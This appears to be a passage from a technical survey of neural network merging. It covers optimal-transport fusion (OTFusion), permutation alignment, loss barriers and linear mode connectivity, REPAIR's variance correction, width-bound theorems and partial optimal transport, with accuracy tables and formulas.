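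The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 10%.

| Networks merged | Best parent | Ensemble | Plain average | Transport average | Plain average, fine-tuned | Transport average, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two VGG11 | 90.50 | 91.34 | 17.02 | 85.98 | 90.39 | 90.73 |
| Two ResNet18 | 93.20 | 93.89 | 18.49 | 77.00 | 93.49 | 93.78 |
| Four VGG11 | 90.51 | 91.77 | 10.00 | 73.31 | 12.40 | 90.91 |
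| Six VGG11 | 90.51 | 91.85 | 10.00 | 72.16 | 11.01 | 91.06 |

The second VGG11 of the first pair scored 90.31% and the second ResNet18 93.11%, nearly as good as the best parents. Alignment raised the accuracy of a merged VGG11 pair from 17% to 86%, but the merged pair still made about 14 errors per 100 pictures, compared with fewer than 10 for either parent. The VGG11 result was not highly tuned, and Singh and Jaggi report in the README that removing one weight-normalisation option raises it to 86.51%. The ResNet18 result is less certain, because an appendix to the same paper lists 67.46%, without explanation, for what appears to be the same merge.

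In these tests, the networks were merged without retraining, but the merged networks beat their parents only after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used the original training data and took up to 100 epochs for VGG11 pairs and 120 for ResNet18, at least a third of the original training time. In a fairer comparison, where the parents received the same extra training, their best scores were 90.53% and 93.51%, and the merged networks were ahead by 0.20 and 0.27 percentage points.

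After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Singh and Jaggi's method beat plain averaging by 0.34 points for VGG11 and 0.29 for ResNet18, each with a single pair of parent networks. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the advantage was within the normal variation for CIFAR-10, which the reviewer put at about 0.3 points, and asked for results from several seeds. Singh and Jaggi also selected the parents' checkpoints by test accuracy and reported the best checkpoint of each fine-tuning run, which makes such small gaps harder to trust.

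The evidence is stronger for larger groups. Plain averages of four or more networks stayed near chance even after extensive retraining at various learning rates, while the aligned averages recovered. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, fine-tuned merges of four, six and eight VGG11 networks averaged 64.3%, 64.6% and 65.1% accuracy over five seeds, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points. The best parents scored 62.9%, 62.9% and 63.2%, and the ensembles 66.3%, 67.0% and 67.3%. The merged networks achieved roughly 40–45% of the ensemble's improvement over the best parent, using only as much computation to run as a single network. The parents received no extra training, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning alone.

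Good accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the matched neurons corresponded. *Model Fusion via Neuron Transplantation* (Öz, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) merges networks without matching any neurons. The method places the networks side by side, deletes the neurons with the smallest weights until the original width remains, and fine-tunes the result. It performed as well as or better than OTFusion and needed less fine-tuning.

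### Matching by weights or by activations

Singh and Jaggi compared matching neurons by their weights with matching them by their activations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The two parent networks had hidden layers of 400, 200 and 100 neurons and scored 97.72% and 97.75%. With exact transport plans, the merged network scored 96.63% when neurons were matched by weights, and 96.21% when they were matched by activations on 200 inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.36 points across samples of inputs for the activation result. Plain averaging gave 73.84%. The two kinds of matching therefore differ by about as much as the activation result varies between samples.

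Small samples were risky. Using plans with some entropic regularisation, Singh and Jaggi obtained the following results:

| Inputs used to match neurons | Merged accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.80 | 6.93 |
| 10 | 75.04 | 11.35 |
| 25 | 90.95 | 3.98 |
| 100 | 95.40 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 95.78 | 0.52 |

With two inputs, matching the neurons worked far worse than not matching them. Many neurons probably respond similarly to two digits, just as the badly chosen inputs in the two-neuron example made every plan equally good.

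Testing A after alignment but before averaging helps separate the errors caused by each step. With exact plans, the aligned network kept its original accuracy of 97.72%, as it should if the plans only reorder neurons. With regularised plans, accuracy fell to 97.01% when neurons were matched by activations and 96.32% when they were matched by weights. The blurring in regularised plans therefore damaged the network before it was averaged with B, while with exact plans all the loss came from averaging.

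Of the two descriptions, the experiments used weights for the VGG11 pair and activations for the ResNet18 pair and the larger VGG11 groups. Another criticism in the NeurIPS reviews was that the paper did not explain these choices. Because the VGG11 pair and the larger groups used different descriptions, part of the drop from 86% for two networks to 73% for four could come from the change of method instead of the number of networks. The drop also fits a concern in the same reviews that averaging more and more distributions would blur them.

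### Why aligned averages lose accuracy

Singh and Jaggi attribute the shortfall on CIFAR-10 partly to OTFusion's greedy algorithm, which picks the best match for each layer in turn and never revises it. Suppose two neurons of A are almost equally close to a neuron of B, but only one has similar outgoing weights. OTFusion will pick whichever is slightly closer in its incoming weights or activations, even if this makes the next layer's weights disagree badly. When it matches by weights, the mistake also distorts the next layer's matching costs.

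Morelli and Eckstein tested this explanation by searching over all layers jointly, which merged small MNIST networks more accurately than the greedy order did. But it didn't remove the loss in every case. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 in two ways, and the individual networks reached about 94.6% accuracy either way. After alignment and averaging, one pair lost very little accuracy, while the other fell to roughly 80%. That pair's training recipe, with 300 epochs and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), resembles the one Singh and Jaggi used for their ResNet18 networks. Their 77% may therefore partly reflect how the parents were trained and not only how the algorithm matched them.

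Averaging causes a further problem even when every match is sensible. A merged layer produces somewhat different activations from either parent, but OTFusion averages the next layer's weights as if its inputs had not changed. In *Model Fusion via Retrofitting*, Luenam, Spanopoulos and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is one reason layer-by-layer methods perform poorly before fine-tuning. Another reason they suggest is that equal averaging gives unimportant neurons as much influence as important ones. Both explanations are hypotheses, but the paper, which Singh co-authored, reports that on newer tests too, OTFusion's merged networks perform worse than their parents before fine-tuning.

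Width reduced the loss in Singh and Jaggi's MNIST experiments. They varied the hidden layers while keeping the task the same:

| Widths of the hidden layers | Best parent (%) | Plain average (%) | Transport average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 10 | 96.91 | 34.82 | 82.91 |
| 200, 100, 50 | 98.00 | 47.30 | 93.93 |
| 400, 200, 100 | 98.13 | 73.51 | 96.70 |
| 1000, 500, 250 | 98.21 | 78.21 | 97.35 |
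| 2000, 1000, 500 | 98.26 | 85.71 | 97.41 |

The trend agrees with the mean-field picture, in which wider layers have closer matches. Most of the improvement came before the third row, and the two widest pairs hardly differed.

### Transferring a skill between networks

OTFusion did best without retraining when each parent network had learned something the other had not. In the MNIST skill-transfer test, Singh and Jaggi trained network A on every example of the digit 4 and 10% of the other digits, and network B on the remaining 90%, with no 4s. They trained both for ten epochs and matched them by activations, using 400 of A's training examples so that B's data could stay private.

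The parents scored 89.78% and 87.35% on the full test set. The best merged network scored 93.11% with no training after the merge, although the method needed unlabelled examples for matching. That score came from the best of several mixing proportions, which a user without labelled test data might not find. Tests with a different special digit, and with only 5% of the other digits in A's share, gave similar results.

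The accuracy to beat was lower than in the same-data tests, because B had seen no examples of a 4 and could get at most about nine-tenths of the test set right, while A had seen few examples of everything else. A merged network could gain accuracy by combining what the two had learned, even if it did each part slightly worse. When Singh and Jaggi removed the special digit, gave the two networks 30% and 70% of the data and started them from the same random weights, the advantage nearly vanished. The parents scored 94.2% and 95.0%, the best transport average 95.3%, the best plain average 95.1% and the ensemble 95.5%.

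The mixing proportion can matter a great deal. Morelli and Eckstein repeated the special-digit test with five pairs of narrower parent networks, which averaged 93.8% and 87.8%. A fully merged network with equal proportions reached 84.1%, below both parents. An equally weighted ensemble reached only 88.1%, so equal mixing was a poor choice even without alignment errors.

Singh and Jaggi also merged four networks, one of which had seen the special digit. The networks started from the same weights and scored between 83.5% and 87.7%. When the specialist counted most in the average, merging with transport scored 93.6%, compared with 80.6% for plain averaging and 95.0% for the ensemble. Other proportions gave between 91.7% and 92.7%. Singh and Jaggi also reported successful transfer in a two-network test where B was twice as wide as A, which makes plain averaging impossible.

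These tests imitate federated learning, in which many devices train on private data and share only their weights. One NeurIPS reviewer found it artificial to separate one special digit from the rest, and questioned why the tests ruled out joint training and fine-tuning, which are both common in practice. Another asked for a comparison with FedMA, a federated method that also aligns neurons. According to Luenam and colleagues, FedMA sends the network back for retraining after aligning each layer, so it solves a different problem from one-shot merging. They also found that existing alignment methods transferred little knowledge without fine-tuning when the parents had trained on different data. The MNIST result may therefore not carry over to harder image tasks.

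### Pruned networks and small students

Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting neurons or channels, often those with the smallest weights. After pruning VGG11, Singh and Jaggi used OTFusion to merge the original network into the pruned one. They matched neurons by their weights, so merging needed no data or training. Deleting 90% of the channels in one layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.3% to 81.5%, and merging raised it to 89.4%. In another layer, deleting 80% of the channels reduced accuracy to 87.6%, and merging raised it to 90.1%. The method also helped when they deleted channels at random.

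A NeurIPS reviewer asked why a network should benefit from merging with a near copy of itself. The transport constraints suggest that merging restores some of what the channels deleted by pruning contributed. If pruning removes 90% of a layer's channels, each remaining channel has ten times the mass of an original channel. Its original counterpart can supply only a tenth of that mass, so the rest must come from deleted channels, ideally similar ones. Morelli and Eckstein describe merging after pruning as exchanging one kind of damage for another, because it blurs processing steps together instead of removing them. They found the exchange worthwhile for VGG11, but for small MNIST networks the better choice seemed to depend on how much of the network they removed.

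In the teacher-student tests, Singh and Jaggi merged a large trained network into a smaller one. Every merged student performed worse than the original student until it was fine-tuned, so "without retraining" again applies only to the merging step.

| Task and width of the teacher relative to the student | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Merged (%) | Student, fine-tuned (%) | Merged, fine-tuned (%) |
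|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 times | 91.22 | 90.66 | 86.73 | 90.67 | 90.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 times | 91.22 | 89.38 | 88.40 | 89.64 | 89.85 |
| MNIST, 2 times | 98.11 | 97.84 | 95.49 | 98.04 | 98.19 |
| MNIST, 10 times | 98.11 | 97.08 | 96.50 | 97.19 | 97.35 |

Merging did less immediate damage when the teacher was much wider than the student, even though a greater difference in width forces more neurons together. The normalisation in the published formulas may explain this. If the experiments used it without correction, aligning a tenfold duplicate of the student would shrink the duplicate's weights to a tenth of their proper size in every layer after the first. The student would then dominate the average, so merging would change it less. The table does not show whether this happened, so the smaller loss is not clear evidence of a better match.

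When data were available, distillation worked at least as well as merging. In the MNIST test with a teacher twice as wide, distilling it into the existing student gave 98.22%, and distilling it into the merged network gave 98.30%. With a teacher ten times as wide, the scores were 97.67% and 97.68%, so merging first made no real difference. Merging followed by ordinary fine-tuning has the practical advantage of avoiding a search for the best distillation settings.

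### A harder case: graph networks

A graph convolutional network processes sets of connected points, such as the bonded atoms of a molecule. At each layer, it combines an atom's values with those of its neighbours and applies the same weight matrix to every atom. This matrix has the same form as the weights of a fully connected layer, so OTFusion needs no changes to align it.

Ormaniec, Vollenweider and Hoskovec (2025), in *Fusion of Graph Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, merged two graph neural networks trained to predict a solubility measure for molecules in the ZINC dataset. They trained the networks on 10,000 molecules and measured mean absolute error, so lower numbers are better.

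| Network | Error | Error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Each parent | 0.42 | – |
| Ensemble | 0.40 | – |
| Transport average | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| Plain average | 2.21 | 0.45 |

Averaging after alignment gave half the error of plain averaging, but still more than two and a half times the parents' error. After up to 40 epochs of fine-tuning, the aligned and unaligned networks were equally good, and neither matched its parents. The result was better on CIFAR-10, where the aligned pairs kept a small lead over the unaligned ones.

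Ormaniec and colleagues aligned the networks' biases and batch normalisation using the plans of the layers they belonged to. Matching neurons by their values after normalisation gave an error of 1.12, compared with 2.04 for the values before it. They also tried ground costs that took the bonds between atoms into account. With exact plans and 100 molecules for matching, the simple distance between activations gave an error of 1.22 and the simplest bond-aware cost gave 1.23. A cost based on a variant of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance gave 1.74, but it was so slow that they could use only two molecules, which makes the comparison unfair.

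Ormaniec and colleagues suggest that graph networks are harder to merge than fully connected ones. In a comparison without batch normalisation, the parents' errors were about 0.47 for graph networks and 0.70 for fully connected networks of similar size. After merging with transport, both kinds had an error of 1.05. The error rose more for the graph networks, but it also started lower, and a single pair of each kind is too little evidence to show that the graph structure was the cause.

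## Low-loss straight paths between aligned networks

Most of the aligned averages described so far were less accurate than the networks that went into them. Either no ordering of the neurons gives a good average, or OTFusion did not find one that does. Researchers investigate this by measuring the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, which has the average as its midpoint.

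### The loss barrier

Let L(θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier between two networks as

B(θ1, θ2) = max over α of [ L(αθ1 + (1 − α)θ2) − αL(θ1) − (1 − α)L(θ2) ],

where α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the loss of the network part of the way along the line. The other two subtract what the loss would be if it changed at a constant rate from one end to the other. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. The loss may dip along the way, since only rises count. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) uses a slightly stricter condition, that the error stays nearly constant along the line.

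In the two-neuron example, take the squared error on the single input (2, 1), with A's output of 1 as the target. A then has a loss of 0 and B a loss of 0.09. Without alignment, the midpoint outputs 0 and has a loss of 1. The barrier is 0.96, at a point slightly nearer to B than the midpoint. The swap doesn't change the function either network computes, but the output now falls steadily from 1 to 0.7 along the line. The loss never rises above the linear interpolation between the losses of A and B, so the barrier is zero.

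Ainsworth and colleagues use an older definition that subtracts the plain average of the losses at the two ends. The two definitions agree when those losses are equal. But if the loss rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.5, the older definition gives a barrier of 0.2 and the newer one gives zero.

Without alignment, barriers between independently trained networks are usually large. Entezari and colleagues measured them in training error. For networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the barrier was 0.02 on MNIST and 0.49 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet18 it was 0.89 and 0.90, so the midpoint between two networks did no better than guessing among ten classes. The barrier rose quickly with depth. As width increased, it rose and then fell, peaking near the size at which a network could just fit its training data.

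### The single-basin conjecture

A basin is a region of low loss around a solution. Every network can be reordered in an enormous number of ways, so its loss landscape contains at least as many copies of each basin. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for wide enough networks, these copies account for nearly all the barriers. Specifically, they proposed that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small batches of data, belong to a set whose members can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them.

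They could not test this directly in deep networks. They searched with simulated annealing, trying random permutations and keeping those that improved the averaged network. This removed the barrier for some shallow networks on MNIST but failed on VGG and ResNet, though a suitable permutation may still exist for those networks.

Their main evidence was therefore indirect. They made many copies of one trained network by shuffling its neurons at random. A permutation can certainly remove the barriers between these copies. They then compared these barriers with the ones between independently trained networks. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers were similar in size and changed in the same way with width, depth and dataset. Ainsworth and colleagues object that barriers of the same height need not have the same cause. Independently trained networks could fall into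 several families separated by barriers that no permutation removes, and the comparison would still give the same result.

The conjecture also covers more than pairs of networks, since each network must have one ordering that works with all the others at once. Aligning B to A and then C to A does not ensure that B and C are aligned to each other, which matters when merging three or more networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the existing evidence supported only the claim about pairs. In its experiments, barriers among three networks fell as the networks became wider, which was the first sign that the stronger claim may hold under some conditions.

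### Weight matching in Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the random search with a method that often takes only seconds and uses no data. Their weight matching looks for the permutations P_l of network B that maximise

Σ_l ⟨W_l^A, P_l W_l^B P_(l-1)^T⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies corresponding entries of two matrices and adds up the products. Reordering does not change the size of B's weights, so maximising this sum is the same as minimising the squared distance between the two networks' weights. The permutation of each hidden layer appears in two terms, once for the layer's incoming weights and once for its outgoing weights. With two or more hidden layers, this makes the problem NP-hard, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that even a guaranteed approximation within a constant factor is out of reach.

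The problem becomes easy if all permutations except one stay fixed. The best P_l then depends only on a table of scores,

S = W_l^A P_(l-1) (W_l^B)^T + (W_(l+1)^A)^T P_(l+1) W_(l+1)^B.

The entry S_ij measures how well neuron i of A agrees with neuron j of B in both incoming and outgoing weights. Finding the one-to-one match with the highest total score is an assignment problem. It is also a transport problem between two layers of equal width and uniform mass, where the ground cost is the squared distance between vectors containing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

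The algorithm starts with every layer in its stored order, visits the hidden layers in random order, solves one assignment problem at each, and repeats until nothing changes. It must stop, because no step lowers the total score and there are only finitely many permutations. The final ordering may not be the best overall, even though no change to a single layer would improve it.

An example from the same paper shows why outgoing weights matter. Networks A and B each have two hidden layers of two neurons and copy their input. A passes the signal through the first neuron of each layer, and B passes it through the second. In the first hidden layer, both networks have incoming weights of 1 and 1 + ε, for a tiny ε. Matching neurons in a single pass from input to output pairs those with identical incoming weights. This merges A's working neuron with a neuron of B whose output is unused, so the merged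 network returns only about half of its input. Weight matching includes the outgoing weights in the score, swaps the neurons of both layers, and produces a merged network that copies its input almost exactly.

How much this helps depends on the network. On Singh and Jaggi's pair of VGG11 networks, weight matching reached 86.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with OTFusion's published 85.98%, and changing one option in OTFusion, as Singh and Jaggi later did, closes nearly all of that gap. On ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, weight matching reached 51.0% and OTFusion 1.4%. With only one pass over the layers, weight matching reached about 7%, so most of its advantage came from revisiting earlier matches.

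### Width, and what a zero barrier means

Ainsworth and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet20 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10. At the standard width, a clear barrier remained after matching. The barrier shrank as the networks became wider and reached zero for large ResNets. This was the first such result for independently trained ResNets. They could not train the VGG-16 at eight times its normal width because it exceeded their hardware's memory. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

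They also found that matching activations performed similarly to weight matching. Learning the permutations by gradient descent on the loss at the midpoint gave slightly lower barriers than either method but took much more computation.

Barriers do not always fall steadily as networks get wider. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate a fixed teacher network and found that the barrier after alignment falls, rises and falls again as width increases, a pattern called double descent. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) examines whether enough width could make alignment unnecessary.

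Merging can also lower the test loss without improving accuracy. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks, the test loss fell to 0.073, from between 0.111 and 0.153 for the originals. Accuracy fell too, to 98.3%, while every original had scored at least 98.5%. The merged network made slightly more mistakes but gave better probability estimates. When they merged two CIFAR-100 networks trained on different mixtures of classes, the merged network again had a lower test loss than either parent but was not more accurate.

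### Connectivity comes from training

Width alone does not guarantee a low-loss straight path between aligned networks. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that perfectly recognise points with x1 < 0 and x2 > 0. Each has two hidden layers of two neurons. Network A tests x2 in the first layer and x1 in the second, and network B does the reverse. The neurons can be ordered within their layers in four ways, but none gives a low-loss line between the networks, because the matching neurons are in different layers. The same construction can be embedded in larger networks.

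This is consistent with the conjecture, which concerns only the solutions that SGD is likely to find. But it means that connectivity depends on the training method as well as the architecture. Ainsworth and colleagues found no low-barrier lines at the start of training, and barriers fell gradually as training went on. Their method also failed for MNIST networks when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, was too low with SGD or too high with Adam, another common optimiser.

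Failures like these are inconclusive, because the search may have missed a good permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues mention concurrent work that connected networks at initialisation using a permutation found at the end of training. They consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, because no one can check every permutation.

### Why averaged activations lose their variance

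The zero-barrier ResNets seem to conflict with Singh and Jaggi's 77% for an aligned ResNet18 pair on the same dataset. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found that much of the difference comes from how averaging changes the activations rather than from the matching.

Let X1 and X2 be the weighted sums that two matched neurons compute before the activation function is applied. In the first hidden layer, the averaged neuron computes ½(X1 + X2). If X1 and X2 have equal variance and correlation ρ, then

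Var(½(X1 + X2)) = ½(1 + ρ) Var(X1).

Perfectly matched neurons have ρ = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.4 in practice, which leaves 70% of the variance. If every layer had the same effect, ten layers would leave less than 3%. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but measurements show the same trend. In an averaged fully connected network with 35 layers, the variance in the last layers was close to zero, and in VGG and ResNet50 it fell more than tenfold. A neuron whose activation barely changes between inputs carries little information about the input.

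REPAIR corrects this by rescaling and shifting each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those of the matching neurons in the two original networks. At a correlation of 0.4, a first-layer neuron needs a scaling factor of 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. For deeper layers, the method measures the necessary statistics by running about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network. It then builds the corrections into the weights and biases, so the architecture stays the same. REPAIR still counts as one-shot merging, but it requires data.

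| Aligned pair | Average (%) | Average after REPAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet20 at 8 times the width, BatchNorm, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet20 at 8 times the width, LayerNorm, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet50 at twice the width, ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

The ResNet18 parents scored 95.5%, so the correction removed nearly all of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the merged ResNet50 still scored 20.1 percentage points below its parents. Doubling the width reduced that gap to 12.9 points, which suggests that harder tasks need wider networks.

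The two ResNet20 rows show that the apparent conflict comes from differences in normalisation. LayerNorm rescales the activations separately for each input, so a loss of variance in one layer does not build up in the next. BatchNorm (batch normalisation) rescales by fixed amounts recorded during training, which no longer suit the averaged network. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm in their CIFAR-10 networks. Singh and Jaggi's networks had no normalisation, so nothing offset the shrinkage.

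Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected network no longer lies on the straight line between the two networks' weights. For standard ResNets, their results therefore support a looser version of the conjecture, in which aligned networks are connected after each neuron is rescaled. The ImageNet result for weight matching also depends on this kind of correction, because Ainsworth and colleagues recomputed the BatchNorm statistics after averaging.

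### Layers as samples from one distribution

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, by Ferbach and colleagues, explains mathematically why width helps. It builds on the earlier picture of two training runs as two random samples from one distribution. Its central assumption is that the neurons of a layer, each a vector of n incoming weights, are independent samples from a single distribution μ.

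If each layer has m neurons, the Wasserstein distance between A's layer and B's shrinks roughly like m^(−1/n), which is very slow when the dimension n is high. Putting a point within distance r of every place in an n-dimensional region takes about (1/r)^n points. For r = 0.1, that is 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions.

In a network with one hidden layer, n is the number of inputs and stays fixed while the hidden layer grows. For this case, Ferbach and colleagues proved a connectivity result for two networks that start from the same distribution of weights and train independently for the same time. For any tolerance and any permitted probability of failure, the result holds if the hidden layer is wide enough and the training steps are small enough for that width. Some permutation of one network's hidden units then makes the output of every network on the straight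 line between the two match, within the tolerance, an ensemble that mixes their outputs in the same proportions. With a convex loss such as squared error, an ensemble's loss is never higher than the same mixture of the two separate losses, so the barrier is at most a small error.

### Errors carried through the layers

In deeper networks, the inputs to a layer already differ between A, the reordered B and the networks between them. Ferbach and colleagues measure how far all of these are from a shared reference vector of activations. Let E_l be a bound on the mean squared distance per neuron at layer l. For normally distributed weights,

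E_(l+1) = 2E_l + 2M_(l+1),

where M_(l+1) is the new error from matching layer l + 1. An error made early therefore doubles at every later layer.

The larger problem is dimension. A neuron in layer l + 1 has one incoming weight for every neuron in layer l, so widening one layer to match it better raises the dimension of the next layer's matching problem. Ferbach and colleagues limit this effect by sorting the neurons of a wide layer into groups that behave almost identically. The next matching problem then has one dimension per group. If k_l is the number of groups that layer l needs, and therefore its minimum width, then

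k_l ≈ (T_l/ε)^(k_(l-1)),

where k_0 is the number of inputs, ε is the permitted error and T_l depends only on the depth of the network and the position of the layer. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors. If every layer is at least this wide, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss barrier is at most 4√c ε/δ², where c is the number of outputs and the loss is convex and changes no faster than the output.

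The required width grows extremely fast from layer to layer. With five inputs (the fewest the theorem covers), ε = 0.1 and every T_l set to 1, the first hidden layer needs 10^5 neurons and the second needs 10^100,000. For one hidden layer, this still improves on an earlier theorem of Entezari and colleagues, which would require about 10^14 neurons in the same example. Both bounds apply to networks with random weights, before any training.

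A matching lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable in the layer-by-layer argument. If the neurons are independent samples from a spread-out distribution and the inputs vary in all n directions, the expected squared difference between the two layers' outputs is at least a constant times m^(−2/n), even with the best permutation.

The lower bound applies to the mismatch in one layer, not to the loss barrier. Two networks can have poorly matched layers and still give a low loss everywhere on the line between them, if later layers are insensitive to most of the difference. So the theorem does not imply that networks of ordinary width must have barriers, and the zero-barrier ResNets have far fewer neurons than the formula requires.

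If training leaves a layer's weights varying almost entirely in d directions, the exponent in the width bound falls from the full dimension to d. With 50 inputs, ε = 0.1 and d = 5, the first hidden layer needs about 10^5 neurons instead of 10^50. This improvement holds only up to a certain width, beyond which the small variation in the other directions matters.

In this theorem, d is a fixed fraction of the previous layer's dimension, so the growth from layer to layer continues. With a fraction of one tenth, the second hidden layer in the example would still need about 10^10,000 neurons. Ferbach and colleagues argue that the growth would stop if d stayed the same in every layer, but their argument requires a further assumption about how activations pass through the network.

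### Are the neurons of a trained layer independent?

Independence holds exactly for the usual random starting weights, and approximately for very wide networks with one hidden layer after training. For deep trained networks, it is an assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it.

Neurons in a layer learn from the same errors, so what one neuron learns affects what the others still need to learn. Coordination between layers could cause a bigger problem. In the counterexample with two tests, if training settled at random on one of the two arrangements, all the neurons in a run would follow it, and their weights would be independent only given that arrangement. Two runs with different arrangements would be samples from different distributions, and extra width would not bring them together. The small image classifiers of Kwok and colleagues, whose barriers did not fall after reordering, could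 be an example.

Independence is also not enough for connectivity at practical widths. Weights are fully independent at initialisation, yet Ainsworth and colleagues found no low-barrier lines there. Ferbach and colleagues can explain this through dimension, because random starting weights vary in every direction and training may concentrate them in fewer. They expect their results to extend to approximately independent weights, with an extra error term, but have not proved it.

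### Effective dimension and a better ground cost

Ferbach and colleagues tested the role of dimension on MNIST. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons by SGD, using learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and four runs for each. For every layer, they computed an effective dimension from a covariance matrix S, which describes how the vectors being matched vary:

Dim(S) = (trace S)² / trace(S²).

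If S has n equal eigenvalues, this equals n. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 2.4, because the last two directions contribute little.

Higher effective dimension generally went with higher barriers, as the theory predicts, though the relation was less clear at the highest learning rate. A similar comparison with VGG16 on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. These correlations are across learning rates, which affect much else about a network, so they do not establish that higher dimension caused the higher barriers. Ferbach and colleagues did not report their results with Adam, which were less clear.

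The same reasoning led them to a new ground cost. Plain weight matching gives every incoming weight equal importance, even if the neuron it comes from is always silent. Their alternative compares two neurons with weights w and w′ by

c(w, w′) = (w − w′)ᵀ Σ (w − w′),

where Σ is the average of a aᵀ over the previous layer's activations a. This equals the average squared difference between the sums that the two neurons compute when both receive the activations a. Differences in the weights from a silent neuron now cost nothing.

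If the activations vary in only a few directions, the matching problem has only that many dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theoretical error for a layer of 512 neurons with 20 incoming weights each, and activations that vary in two directions, is 512^(−2/20), or 0.54, with plain weight matching and 512^(−2/2), or 0.002, with the new cost. In the MNIST experiments, the new cost gave substantially lower barriers than plain weight matching at every learning rate. However, it needs data to estimate Σ, and Ferbach and colleagues left extending it to convolutional layers for later work.

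### The choice of optimiser

Work from 2025 and 2026 also considers curved paths, a weaker requirement than straight ones. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studied linear networks, which have no activation function, with invertible weight matrices. Their zero-loss solutions fall into separate groups according to the signs of determinants, and no continuous zero-loss path connects one group to another. Swapping two neurons reverses such a sign, so any two zero-loss solutions can be connected by a zero-loss path after a suitable permutation. The path may be curved, so the result does not guarantee that the average of the two solutions has low loss.

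In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether the optimiser determines which solutions connect. They compared AdamW, the standard optimiser for large networks, with Muon, a newer one that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Both use weight decay of strength λ. If AdamW converges, no single weight exceeds 1/λ in size. Muon instead keeps every singular value of a weight matrix below 1/λ, so the matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than that factor.

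For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues proved that the perfect solutions within each optimiser's limits form a connected set if the network is wide enough. For Muon, a sufficient width is four times the number of possible activation patterns, where a pattern specifies which training examples activate a neuron. The number of patterns can grow as a high power of the number of examples, so this width too is far larger than people use. The AdamW and Muon sets may or may not overlap, depending on λ and the data. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a narrow network in which the two optimisers reach different perfect solutions, and every path between them raises the loss.

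In experiments with GPT-2, straight paths between separately trained models crossed a substantial loss barrier, though plain interpolation ignores the symmetries of transformers. Curved low-loss paths connected models trained with the same optimiser, and also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model. The singular values of the weights kept the optimiser's typical distribution along same-optimiser paths, but changed smoothly from one distribution to the other along paths between optimisers. Some of the models on the paths between optimisers generalised better to unfamiliar data.

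## Merging only the neurons that match

The methods described so far give every neuron a partner, even when nothing in the other network resembles it. Averaging such a pair mixes two unrelated computations in one neuron. A merge can instead average only the neurons that match well and copy the others unchanged, but this makes the merged network wider.

Take two networks, C and D, that share one hidden neuron and differ in the other:

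| Network | Hidden neurons | Outgoing weights | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (2, 0), (0, 1) | +1, −1 | 2r(x1) − r(x2) |
| D | (2, 0), (0, −1) | +1, +1 | 2r(x1) + r(−x2) |
| Full merge | (2, 0), (0, 0) | +1, 0 | 2r(x1) |
| Partial merge | (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | +1, −½, +½ | 2r(x1) − ½x2 |

The best permutation pairs the neurons in their stored order. The second pair then cancels, so the merged network's output doesn't depend on x2. The partial merge keeps both neurons in that pair and halves their outgoing weights. It computes exactly the same function as an ensemble of C and D, with three hidden neurons instead of four.

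### Partial optimal transport

Partial optimal transport chooses which neurons to leave out and how to match the rest in a single step. Let α now stand for the share of mass that stays unmatched. The plan T minimises the same total cost Σ_ij T_ij C_ij as before, but under looser constraints:

Σ_j T_ij ≤ 1/n for every i, Σ_i T_ij ≤ 1/m for every j, and Σ_ij T_ij = 1 − α.

Only the total is fixed, so a neuron can send or receive less than its full share. In the earlier example with two neurons in A and three in B, a sixth of the mass had to go from A's neuron for x1 to a neuron for x2. With α = 1/6, that mass stays where it is, and the transport cost falls from 0.31 to about 0.008.

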